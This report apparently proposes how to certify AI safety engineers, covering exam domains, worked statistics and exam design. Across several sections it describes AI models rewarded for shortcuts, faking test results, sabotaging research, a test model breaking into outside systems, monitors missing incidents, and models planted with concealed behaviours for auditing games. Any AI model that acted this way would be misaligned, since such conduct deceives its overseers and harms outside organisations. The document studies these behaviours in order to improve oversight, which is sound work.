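An examiner could ask which of two subjects leads a chatbot to answer more requests that it should refuse. The chatbot refuses 80.6 per cent of requests involving violence or extremism, which make up 0.79 per cent of all requests. It refuses 84.8 per cent of requests for sexual content, which make up 5.93 per cent. The answer is sexual content, despite its higher refusal rate:

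violence and extremism: 0.194 × 0.0079 ≈ 0.0015

sexual content: 0.152 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0090

The refusal rates and request shares come from Yu and colleagues. They rank violence first, at 0.0115, but that figure does not follow from their formula. A strong candidate would add that the calculation does not account for how much harm each answer does.

### How training shapes behaviour and goes wrong

In this domain, an engineer checks what a training task really rewards, measures whether the model takes shortcuts more often as training goes on, and fixes or removes tasks that have no legitimate solution. She needs a working knowledge of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score.

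Researchers have long known that models learn unintended shortcuts when those shortcuts earn rewards, and OpenAI says that all leading language models do this. Deciding which shortcuts to discourage is hard, because users often want the quicker method. Causes are also hard to trace. Anthropic searched for the source of one model's tendency to explain away evidence that its targets were real and found no single cause, though adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the tendency on one test.

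Here is a possible question. A model's success rate at writing programs rises from 60 to 85 per cent during training. Reviewers read 100 successful answers from each stage and find two shortcuts at the start and 35 at the end. Has the model become better at programming? The candidate should remove the shortcuts:

start: 0.60 × 0.98 ≈ 59%

end: 0.85 × 0.65 ≈ 55%

The results give no evidence of improvement. They do not show a decline either, because the reviewers read only 100 answers, and the true final figure could be anywhere from about 47 to 63 per cent.

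### Evaluation design and statistics

Before a test, the engineer states what decision the result should inform and checks that a model can pass in the intended way. Afterwards, she calculates the uncertainty and reports the settings so that others can repeat the test. In OpenAI's cybersecurity test, no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, so a model that scored 70 per cent would have solved about 90 per cent of the tasks that any model has solved. A reader who did not know about the unsolved tasks would underestimate the model's ability.

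There is now some official agreement on how to evaluate AI. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), announces the first guidance agreed by a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The guidance covers choosing a test, making results comparable, bringing out a model's full ability and keeping logs. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the network's Canadian member, adds that almost every evaluation should report confidence intervals. Evaluators are still debating how to test a whole system rather than the model alone, and how much of a test to keep secret so that developers don't train models on it.

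The Canadian guidance contains a good basis for a question. One model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 87. Is the second model better? The difference is four points, but its margin of error is about ten:

1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 100) ≈ 0.10

The test therefore does not show that the second model is better. With about 610 questions for each model, the margin would fall to four points. If both models answered the same questions, a strong candidate would also compare them question by question, which can detect a smaller difference.

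### Evidence from model internals

Engineers who study a model's internal activity have to test their probes on examples unlike the training examples, then decide whether the results confirm or contradict the model's written reasoning. They need to understand how language models process text and why a probe can detect a pattern that has no effect on the model's behaviour.

Researchers agree that written reasoning is an incomplete record of why a model acted. In July, Anthropic nevertheless wrote that its models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew the claim in September, saying it should not have relied solely on what the model said it believed. Researchers still disagree about whether internal activity can reveal a model's beliefs. Anthropic's analysis of its most worrying case only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

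A question on this subject might give the accuracy of a probe. On known examples, it flags 90 per cent of transcripts in which a model recognises a test, and 10 per cent of the others. It flags 180 of 1,000 new transcripts. In how many did the model recognise the test? The estimated share is

(0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10

or about 100 transcripts, so half of the 180 flags are probably false alarms. The candidate should also say that this holds only if the probe is as accurate on the new transcripts as on the known examples.

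### Safeguards, containment and monitoring

The engineer tries every route out of a test environment before a model runs there, gives each system only the access it needs, and plants known violations to see whether the monitors detect them. Most of this knowledge comes from information security, including the well-established rule of using several independent layers of protection.

Experts disagree about whether tests should include internet access. Irregular says some tests are unrealistic without it, because real attackers use the internet. OpenAI now forbids direct internet access for its riskiest work.

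The evidence on monitors that read a model's reasoning is mixed. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new monitors would have missed its most worrying incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Both companies tested their monitors on incidents they already knew about, which is easier than catching new ones.

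Anthropic's first review suggests a question about searching logs. A company has 141,006 transcripts, and six contain a serious breach. If staff read 1,000 at random, how likely are they to find at least one of the six? The chance is only about 4 per cent:

1 − (1 − 1,000 / 141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.04

They would have to read about 55,000 transcripts for a 95 per cent chance. The company therefore needs an automated search, and somebody has to check that it covers all the transcripts.

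### Safety cases and release decisions

A reviewer identifies the unsupported steps in a safety case and says what new evidence would change the recommendation. An engineer may also have to advise whether to release a model, delay it or restrict its use. Both need to understand how test evidence applies to real use and be able to explain the remaining doubt to a manager.

A reviewer can accept a conclusion without accepting the whole argument. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers have no agreed rule for how much weight to give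 a period without major incidents, or for how much risk is acceptable.

In August the developer discovers that an early version of the same model broke into outside systems during a test in January. This weakens the argument from the quiet period, because a serious incident went unnoticed for seven months. It does not prove the conclusion wrong, since the incident involved an unfinished version tested without the usual safeguards. The reviewer should ask how the developer would have detected an incident in public use, and reconsider the conclusion if the answer is poor.

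### Incident response and disclosure

When an alarm goes off, the engineer on duty must quickly decide whether to stop the system. She must also preserve the records and reach someone with the authority to act. Later, she or a colleague informs the people affected and explains what happened. The work requires practice as well as knowledge, because alarms are often false and stopping a large test is expensive.

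OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. Companies also accept that they should tell the organisations affected, but they disagree about telling the public when a model stops before doing any known harm. Google thought it did not have to. However, Anthropic found its own cases only because OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. This is a strong argument for publishing such cases, even when the company sees no misconduct by its model.

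An examiner could invent costs for a decision like the one OpenAI's staff faced on 27 June. Pausing a test might cost £20,000 but prevent a £5 million loss if the breach is real. Candidates would calculate how likely a real breach must be before pausing is worthwhile.

20,000 / 5,000,000 = 0.4%

The engineer should pause even if she is 99 per cent sure that the alarm is false.

### Professional duties and law

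An engineer must recognise a conflict of interest, refuse to sign a claim that the evidence does not support, and know which laws apply to the work. If she tests models for a client, she should agree with the client in advance on who will warn any outsider harmed by a test. Irregular wants companies to arrange in advance how they will share transcripts and other evidence after an incident.

Under the Canadian guidance, evaluators should disclose their relationship with a model's developer. It is less clear when an engineer may break a confidentiality agreement to warn the public, and the answer may differ between countries.

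Examination questions on law can have firm answers. For example, under California's AB 1405, an auditor may not accept a job with a client during an audit, even if the job starts after the audit ends. But an engineer in Manchester has little use for this rule, so the common examination should cover general duties and leave local law to a short separate test.

### Proposed weights

The weights below are a proposal, and no survey supports them. The middle column sorts 15 of the failures described above by domain.

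| Domain | Failures in the 2026 cases | Proposed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | 1: no test of a task without a permitted solution | 12% |
| How training shapes behaviour | 1: rewarded shortcuts | 12% |
| Evaluation design and statistics | 4: possibly impossible tasks; confusion with a supplier; unstated limits; a real company's name | 22% |
| Evidence from model internals | 1: a claim about beliefs based on stated reasoning | 6% |
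| Safeguards, containment and monitoring | 3: a shared credential; unchecked internet routes; unwatched logs | 20% |
| Safety cases and release decisions | 1: resuming tests too soon | 12% |
| Incident response and disclosure | 4: observations that didn't reach leaders; an alarm that stopped nothing; Google's late disclosure; an incomplete account | 10% |
| Professional duties and law | 0 | 6% |

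Incident response accounts for more than a quarter of the failures but only a tenth of the proposed examination. It gets less weight partly because it has few main rules. Every known incident also involves a response, so a list of incidents exaggerates its share of the job. Training and safety cases get more weight than the failure count suggests because mistakes in them are harder for outsiders to see. Model internals get little weight because most engineers outside the AI laboratories cannot study the internals of the models they work with.

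A proper survey would cover at least four groups: staff at AI laboratories, government institutes, outside evaluators and auditors, and companies that use AI systems. For a margin of error of five percentage points in each group, the organisers would need about

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384

replies per group, or some 1,500 in all, and ideally from a random sample. Respondents would say how often they do each task and how much harm would follow if somebody did it badly. Only people who do a task should rate its importance, so that a rare specialism does not disappear from the average. The organisers should also collect incidents in confidence, including successes and near misses, which companies rarely publish.

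### Existing courses and syntheses

Several courses already cover parts of this list. ARENA, a training programme in London for people who want to do technical AI safety work, consists largely of programming exercises. Participants train neural networks, study the internals of language models, practise reinforcement learning and build evaluations. These exercises prepare them well for the domains on training, evaluation and internals. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, relies more on reading and online discussion, and its courses cover governance as well as technical safety.

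Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, is the most useful of these for hazard analysis because it has chapters on safety engineering and complex systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the evidence on what AI systems can do, the risks they pose and ways to manage them. It is written mainly for policymakers, but examiners could use it to check which questions experts still consider open.

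An examining body could take much of its reading list from these sources, but none of them started from an analysis of what an engineer's job involves. They focus on why AI systems may be dangerous and how researchers study them, whereas many of the failures in 2026 were more mundane. Two firms did not agree on test settings, nobody noticed that an invented company had the same name as a real one, and a warning did not reach the right manager. Teachers would need new material on suppliers, alarms and disclosure, and the incident reports are a good place to start.

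### Whether the field is settled enough

Computer scientists opposed the American software engineering licence partly because they doubted that a settled body of knowledge existed. The objection is stronger for AI safety, because nobody knows how to train a model that will reliably behave well in every situation. An official list could also give unproven methods undue authority. Anthropic, which employs many specialists, changed its explanation of a set of incidents within six weeks and calls the subject "unsettled science".

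Examiners can test whether candidates know how to run a sound test and recognize the limits of the evidence, even for problems nobody has solved. For example, in July Anthropic treated a model's written reasoning as evidence of what the model believed, a view it later changed. Its own tests had already shown that models do not always write down what influences them, so an exam question about that limit would have had a firm answer. Checking whether a test environment has an internet connection likewise requires no theory of AI alignment.

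This reply works best for evaluation, containment and incident response, which make up just over half of the proposed weights. It works less well for training and model internals, where an engineer can know all the limits of the evidence and still have no good method to choose. Passing would show that an engineer can recognise a weak argument for a model's safety, but not that they can make the model safe. An engineer who knows the limits of the evidence may also still ignore them when there are 48 hours to finish an evaluation.

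### One credential or several

Few people could master all eight domains. An engineer who studies model internals, for example, might be a poor choice to run an incident team. Specialist credentials, like those in railway signalling and penetration testing, would give employers a better idea of what a holder can do than a single general credential would.

A general credential is useful because many of the 2026 failures involved more than one specialism. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The staff who answered the alarm on 27 June traced it to a cybersecurity test, where strange network activity is normal. Someone who also knew how training can reward shortcuts might have asked whether the agents were still doing their assigned task.

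The number of candidates also matters. If 600 people took one general examination, the margin of error on the difficulty of each question would be about four percentage points. If the same 600 split equally among five specialist examinations, the margin would be about nine points, and each examination would need its own question writers and judges.

Candidates should probably take a common examination and then qualify in one specialism. The examination would cover the basics of all eight domains, and candidates would have to pass separately the questions on evaluation, containment and incident response. The specialisms could be evaluation, training and model internals, safeguards and monitoring, and safety case review. A new certifying body could start with evaluation, where official guidance already exists, and add the others as it finds enough candidates and examiners. The certificate should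 name the holder's specialism so that employers do not, for example, hire an expert in model internals to contain a dangerous test.

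## How an examination could test judgement about AI systems

An engineer could know every accepted rule in those eight domains and still choose the wrong test for a new model. To find out whether candidates can apply this knowledge, examiners would have to watch them investigate something and explain their conclusions. The design below has three parts, each of which candidates would have to pass separately.

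| Part | What the candidate does | What examiners can measure | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written paper, two hours | Answers questions on which experts agree | Knowledge of statistics, containment and the limits of common kinds of evidence | Whether the candidate would think of the right question unprompted |
| Practical, two days | Investigates AI models, some with a fault that the examiners planted | Whether the candidate finds the problem and knows how sure to be | Skill at finding faults that nobody knows how to plant |
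| Oral, one hour after a morning's reading | Defends a safety case that contains a hidden flaw | Whether the candidate notices the flaw and admits it to someone who wants a release | Whether the candidate would do so with a job at stake |

The written paper is the easiest to build, because certifying bodies have decades of practice writing them. A candidate might read a table of test results and choose the conclusion it supports from a list of four. Judges could set the cut score by the Angoff method, since they would at least agree on the answers. The paper would screen out people who can't calculate a margin of error, but it would share the CISSP exam's weakness of giving candidates the possible answers.

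### Searching a model for a planted fault

In the practical exam, examiners would train a model to misbehave in a particular way and ask candidates to find the flaw. The examiners would know the answer because they had planted the flaw themselves, as OffSec does with the weaknesses in its OSCP machines.

AI researchers have already tried this as a game. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an aim and conceal it, then asked four teams to investigate. Three of the four found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that people can do the task, but four teams are too few to show how hard it is, and a team's success is weak evidence of any one member's ability.

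*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents. A single agent solved it 13 per cent of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings solved it 42 per cent of the time. The agents' success depended on tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data. An examiner would therefore have to give every candidate the same tools, or the practical exam would partly measure who had the best ones.

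A later game looks much more like an examination. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, acted as the auditor and judged five models in two hours. Three sabotaged Anthropic's work and two did not. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for the three saboteurs and below 50 per cent for the other two, so he was right about all five. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32.

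Bowman had help from an automated agent that had tested the models and written reports on them. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. He found the other two by reading the conversations that the agent had rated most worrying. The task was easier because the saboteurs did not try to hide. One expert's success also can't show whether the task would separate good candidates from poor ones.

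*AuditBench* has enough models for a series of examinations. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. One model flatters every user. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. When a third can't solve a programming problem, it writes code that produces the expected test results and presents it as a complete solution.

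An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its attempts, and the best additional tool raised this to 58 per cent. The agent could make ten guesses per attempt, and one correct guess was enough. An examiner should allow fewer guesses, because a candidate could write down the ten most common faults without investigating anything.

The agent often had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. For example, it read descriptions of a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation and mistook this for flattery. Examiners could give separate marks for finding evidence and for interpreting it, which would show unsuccessful candidates what to work on.

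The 56 models are public, so candidates could practise on them, but a certifying body could not use them in the examination. Anthropic points out that people can't play an auditing game twice, because they know the answer the second time. Each sitting would need new models. Examiners could estimate how difficult these are by first having AI agents investigate them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran agents 16 times for each model and set of tools, which gives a rough figure, with a margin of error of up to 25 percentage points. AI agents also fail in ways that people don't, for example by losing track of a long investigation.

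### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A candidate who is good at finding planted faults may only have learned how examiners plant them. In *AuditBench*, the agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents describing their behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which were trained on example conversations and more strongly trained against confessing. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so an examiner who changed the training method between sittings could double the difficulty even if the faults stayed the same.

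*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using three harmless faults: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when military matters come up.

Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, checked 80 published models that followed a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. The models' ordinary conversation was about 86 per cent as good as the original model's. Their written reasoning scored 47 on a scale where 100 means a judge cannot tell it from the original's. A candidate might notice such a model's odd prose within minutes without learning how to find a fault in a model that writes fluently.

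Damage doesn't always make a fault easier to find, though. In 19 versions of the cake, food and submarine models, one tool for reading a model's internals worked better the closer the model was to the undamaged original. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave a small, readable trace that a natural fault would not. Examiners therefore can't just raise the pass mark on the assumption that planted faults are too easy to find.

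They can run checks before using a model. Following Wang and colleagues, they would measure how often the fault appears when it should and when it shouldn't, whether the model still knows as much and converses as well, and whether its reasoning and internal activity look normal. If it fails, they can blend it with the original:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × faulty weights

At q = 1 the model keeps the whole fault and all the damage, and at q = 0 it is the original model. Examiners would look for a value in between at which the fault still appears reliably but the model otherwise behaves normally. They could also use q to adjust the difficulty.

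Wang and colleagues built medical models that would work well in a practical exam. One tends to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. A candidate could give it many pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's sex and compare its answers. Rheumatoid arthritis is more common in women, so the candidate would also have to judge how much of the difference a good doctor would accept. A candidate who reported any difference as a fault would not have understood the planted behaviour, even though they had found it.

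The practical should also include some natural faults. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes several that researchers found by reading records of AI tests. In one case, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute found that a model had refused about 30 per cent of its tasks. Anyone who saw only the score would have underestimated the model. An examiner could give candidates the score and the records and ask how capable the model is. But nobody has a complete list of natural faults, so the answer key may be incomplete.

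An exam that uses planted faults can also contain real problems that the examiners don't know about. One of the two innocent models in Bowman's game had written a clearly false report while it was supposed to be monitoring another system. A candidate who finds such a problem deserves credit, so markers need to be able to repeat her test.

### When the evidence does not settle the matter

Some tasks should have no fault to find, or too little evidence to tell whether there is one. Otherwise candidates would learn to keep looking until they had a fault to report, and employers would get engineers who never admit that they don't know.

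Examiners can build such a task so that it still has a right answer. Suppose they tell candidates that half the models in a set have a fault, which shows in 1 per cent of conversations. The candidate receives 30 conversations from one model, all of them clean. A faulty model would produce 30 clean conversations with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, and a sound one always would. The chance that this model is faulty is therefore

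0.74 / (0.74 + 1) ≈ 0.43

or 43 per cent, hardly lower than before she read anything. The right answer is that the evidence does not settle the matter. A strong candidate would add that 300 clean conversations would bring the chance down to about 5 per cent. With real models nobody supplies the starting figure of one half or the rate of 1 per cent, so she should also say how her answer would change if they were wrong.

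Candidates should earn full marks for answering "uncertain" when that is right and none when the evidence is clear. They should not know in advance how many tasks of each kind to expect. In an automated test in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI auditors could label each claim in a research report as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, but only "misrepresented" counted as a detection. This was reasonable for measuring how many false claims the auditors caught, but candidates marked in the same way would soon stop answering "uncertain".

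### Defending a flawed safety case

For the oral exam, the candidate spends a morning with a safety case and then defends it before two examiners, one of whom plays a manager in a hurry. Suppose the case is about a shop's refund agent and claims that at most one refund in 1,000 is improper. The evidence is 3,000 test conversations without an improper refund, which would be just enough to support the claim if the conversations were independent. But according to an appendix, the testers wrote 150 complaints and ran each one 20 times. If repeated complaints mostly produce the same result, the shop has closer to 150 independent trials, and the upper bound on the rate of improper refunds is 3/150, or one in 50.

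A good candidate would tell the manager that the claim fails and suggest an alternative, such as a test with thousands of different complaints or a launch in which a clerk approves every refund. The examiner might reply that another shop has used the same agent for two months without trouble. The candidate should then ask how that shop would have noticed any trouble. Examiners can learn from this exchange whether she changes her mind for good reasons, which they could not see in a written answer.

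*DiscoveryAgent* is a useful source of flaws for an examination. Its researchers corrupted the claims in a report by changing a value or a sample size, overstating an effect, deleting a caveat, or describing a check that nobody had carried out. In a separate study, all the human reviewers received the same corrupted paper, so that nobody had an easier one. A certifying body could give every candidate the same paper only if they all took the oral at about the same time. With 200 candidates and ten pairs of examiners, the interviews would take 20 hours, long enough for the flaw to become known, so the body would probably need several cases of similar difficulty.

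Examiners may mistake fluency for competence in an oral examination. Standard questions and a recording that a third examiner can review would help. Candidates who find speaking difficult should be able to answer in writing.

### Marking when experts disagree

Siddique argues that five experienced engineers who analyse the same system will draw up five different fault trees, the diagrams that trace an accident back to its possible causes. If so, markers can't compare a candidate's analysis with a model answer. They can use a rubric, a list of what earns marks, which covers the reasoning and leaves the final recommendation open. For the refund agent, a rubric might look like this:

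| What the candidate does | Marks |
|---|---|
| Notices that the 3,000 conversations are not independent | 6 |
| Works out roughly how much weaker this makes the claim | 4 |
| Names evidence that would repair the case | 4 |
| Makes a recommendation that fits the remaining doubt | 4 |
| Explains it so that the manager could act on it | 2 |

One candidate might recommend delaying the launch and another might recommend launching with human approval, and both could get all 20 marks. A candidate who recommended a delay because "AI is unpredictable" would get very few marks, even if the examiners agreed with the delay.

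Two people should mark each answer without seeing each other's marks. If they differ by more than, say, three marks out of 20, they discuss their reasons, and a third marker decides if they still disagree. With 200 candidates, eight practical tasks and 20 minutes for each marking, double marking would take about 1,070 hours, or 27 working weeks. A small certifying body might save time by marking everything once and re-marking only the results near the cut score, but it would then miss serious marking mistakes in results that seemed to be clear passes or fails.

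The examiners' own answers also need checking. In an experiment in *DeepFact* (2026), experts working alone checked claims from AI-written research reports. They were highly confident, but on claims with known answers they were right only 60.8 per cent of the time. They did considerably better when they reviewed an AI agent's verdict and its reasons. An answer key written by one confident specialist may therefore contain many errors. At least one other expert should try each task before any candidate does, then compare answers with its author.

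Since confidence can be so misleading, examiners should also score how well candidates judge their own. The Brier rule does this for any question that turns out to have a yes-or-no answer:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

In this invented example, two candidates state the probability that each of five models has a planted fault. The outcome is 1 if the model has a fault and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better.

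| Model | Fault? | Cautious candidate | Score | Certain candidate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | No | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 5 | No | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Average | | | 0.11 | | 0.20 |

Both candidates were wrong about the third model and right about the others. The cautious candidate scores better because she had some doubt about the model she misjudged. The certain candidate scores only a little better than someone who answered 0.5 every time, who would average 0.25.

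Candidates can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If a candidate really believes that the probability is q but states p, she expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q. With only five models, luck still matters a great deal, so examiners would want perhaps 40 such answers from each candidate.

The Brier rule cannot score a candidate's judgement about whether a model is safe enough to release, because there is no measurable outcome to compare the answer with. Examiners can come closer to testing this judgement by asking candidates to predict a result that the examiners have measured but not disclosed. For example, they could run the refund agent through 10,000 further conversations and ask candidates how likely it is that more than ten ended in an improper refund.

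### How many tasks, and how many wrong passes

A candidate may do well on one practical task because she happens to have seen a similar fault before. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how reliability improves when examiners add more tasks of the same kind:

reliability of k tasks = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of a single task. Nobody has measured r for a task like these. With an invented value of 0.35, the formula gives:

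| Tasks | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.81 |

Eight tasks are enough for a reliability of 0.8. At two hours each, they would take sixteen hours, so the practical needs two long days. Doubling the number to sixteen would raise reliability only to about 0.9. The formula assumes that the tasks are equally good measures of the same skill. Eight tasks that all involved chatbots that flatter users might well produce consistent scores, but employers would learn only how well candidates handle one kind of fault.

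The Spearman-Brown formula also applies to markers. If one marker's marks had a reliability of 0.6, the average of two markers' marks would have a reliability of 0.75.

Even a reliable examination passes some candidates who are not competent. Suppose, again using invented figures, that 200 candidates take it, 60 per cent of them are competent, and it passes 85 per cent of the competent candidates and 20 per cent of the others.

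| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 102 | 18 | 120 |
| Not competent | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 118 | 82 | 200 |

Of the 118 people who pass, 16 are not competent, or about one in seven. This share depends on who applies as well as on the examination. If only 30 per cent of the candidates were competent, 51 competent people and 28 who are not competent would pass, so more than a third of the certificates would go to people who should not have them. This could easily happen if employers began to demand the credential and people rushed to get it.

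Allowing second attempts raises the share of certificates that go to incompetent candidates. If everyone who failed the first time tried again with the same chances, about 13 more incompetent candidates and about 15 more competent ones would pass. Roughly 29 of 146 certificates, or one in five, would then belong to incompetent candidates. A certifying body could raise the cut score, but that would also turn away more competent people, and the field has few of them. It might do better to make candidates wait six months before retaking the exam and show what they have learned since.

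### Candidates who use AI models

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar examination for American lawyers, and researchers at Microsoft found that it scored more than 20 points above the passing mark on questions from the physicians' licensing examination. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a certifying body should assume that a current one could pass a multiple-choice paper on settled knowledge. It could check by giving a model the paper before each sitting.

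Candidates who take the written paper at home could use AI to pass with very little knowledge of their own, so it should be taken in a test centre, under supervision and without AI. Engineers need this knowledge even if they can look things up at work, because one who doesn't know that 30 clean trials prove very little may not think to ask, and can't tell when a model's answer is wrong.

The practical should allow AI because people use these tools at work, which is the reason TCM Security gives for allowing them in its own examinations. In *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering*, Alenezi (2026) reports that the share of software developers using AI tools rose from about 76 per cent in 2024 to 84 per cent in 2025, while their trust in the results fell. He concludes that universities should teach judgement and checking rather than how to produce code.

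Making the tasks harder will not stop AI models from affecting the result. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors with AI help did little better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research, and that the best AI models working alone probably identified more of the sabotage. Nearly everyone would fail a practical exam with tasks that difficult, and some who passed might only have copied a model's answer.

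Examiners need tasks on which a competent person can add something to the AI's work. Bowman's game is a good pattern, because the automated summary missed two of the three saboteurs and he found them by reading further. Candidates could all receive the same AI-written report, with known omissions, and earn marks for what they correct or add. Examiners would have to try each task on the newest models shortly before the exam, since the task would be useless if a model could find the omissions itself.

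All candidates should have the same AI assistant and the same allowance for using it, so that no one can buy a better result. The examiners should keep a log of what each candidate asked. For at least one task, candidates could submit their own list of hazards before the assistant becomes available. This arrangement, one of those Siddique describes, would let markers see both what candidates thought of alone and how well they used the assistant.

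### Renewal and the wording of the certificate

The certificate should expire unless its holder passes a supervised test of new material every year. Holders should also repeat the eight-task practical every two years, with recent models. A single practical task each year should not replace it, because one task has a reliability of 0.35, which is too low to justify taking away someone's title. Repeating all eight tasks every two years is a heavier burden than most certifying bodies impose, and some good engineers would let the certificate lapse, but models change too much for a longer gap.

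An online register should show whether each certificate is current, since employers will go on seeing expired ones on CVs. The certificate itself should be specific enough for a reader outside the field to know what the holder did:

> Jane Smith passed the examination in AI safety engineering, with a specialism in evaluation, in March 2028. She answered a supervised paper without AI, used an AI assistant to investigate eight language models released in 2027, and defended one safety case. This certificate expires in March 2029. The examiners did not test whether she can find faults of kinds that nobody has yet learned to plant, or faults in a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. They did not test her on robots, vehicles or medical devices, or in the specialisms of training and model internals, safeguards and monitoring, or safety case review. They did not observe her at work,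 and do not know whether she would oppose a release that her employer wanted. No study has yet shown that systems checked by certificate holders cause less harm.

Few certifying bodies would want to print the second paragraph, because it makes the credential harder to sell. An accreditor or a regulator could require it. California's Government Operations Agency, for example, could require auditors who list a certification in the state register to state its exclusions there. Once the certifying body has followed enough holders to estimate how many should not have passed, it should add that figure too.
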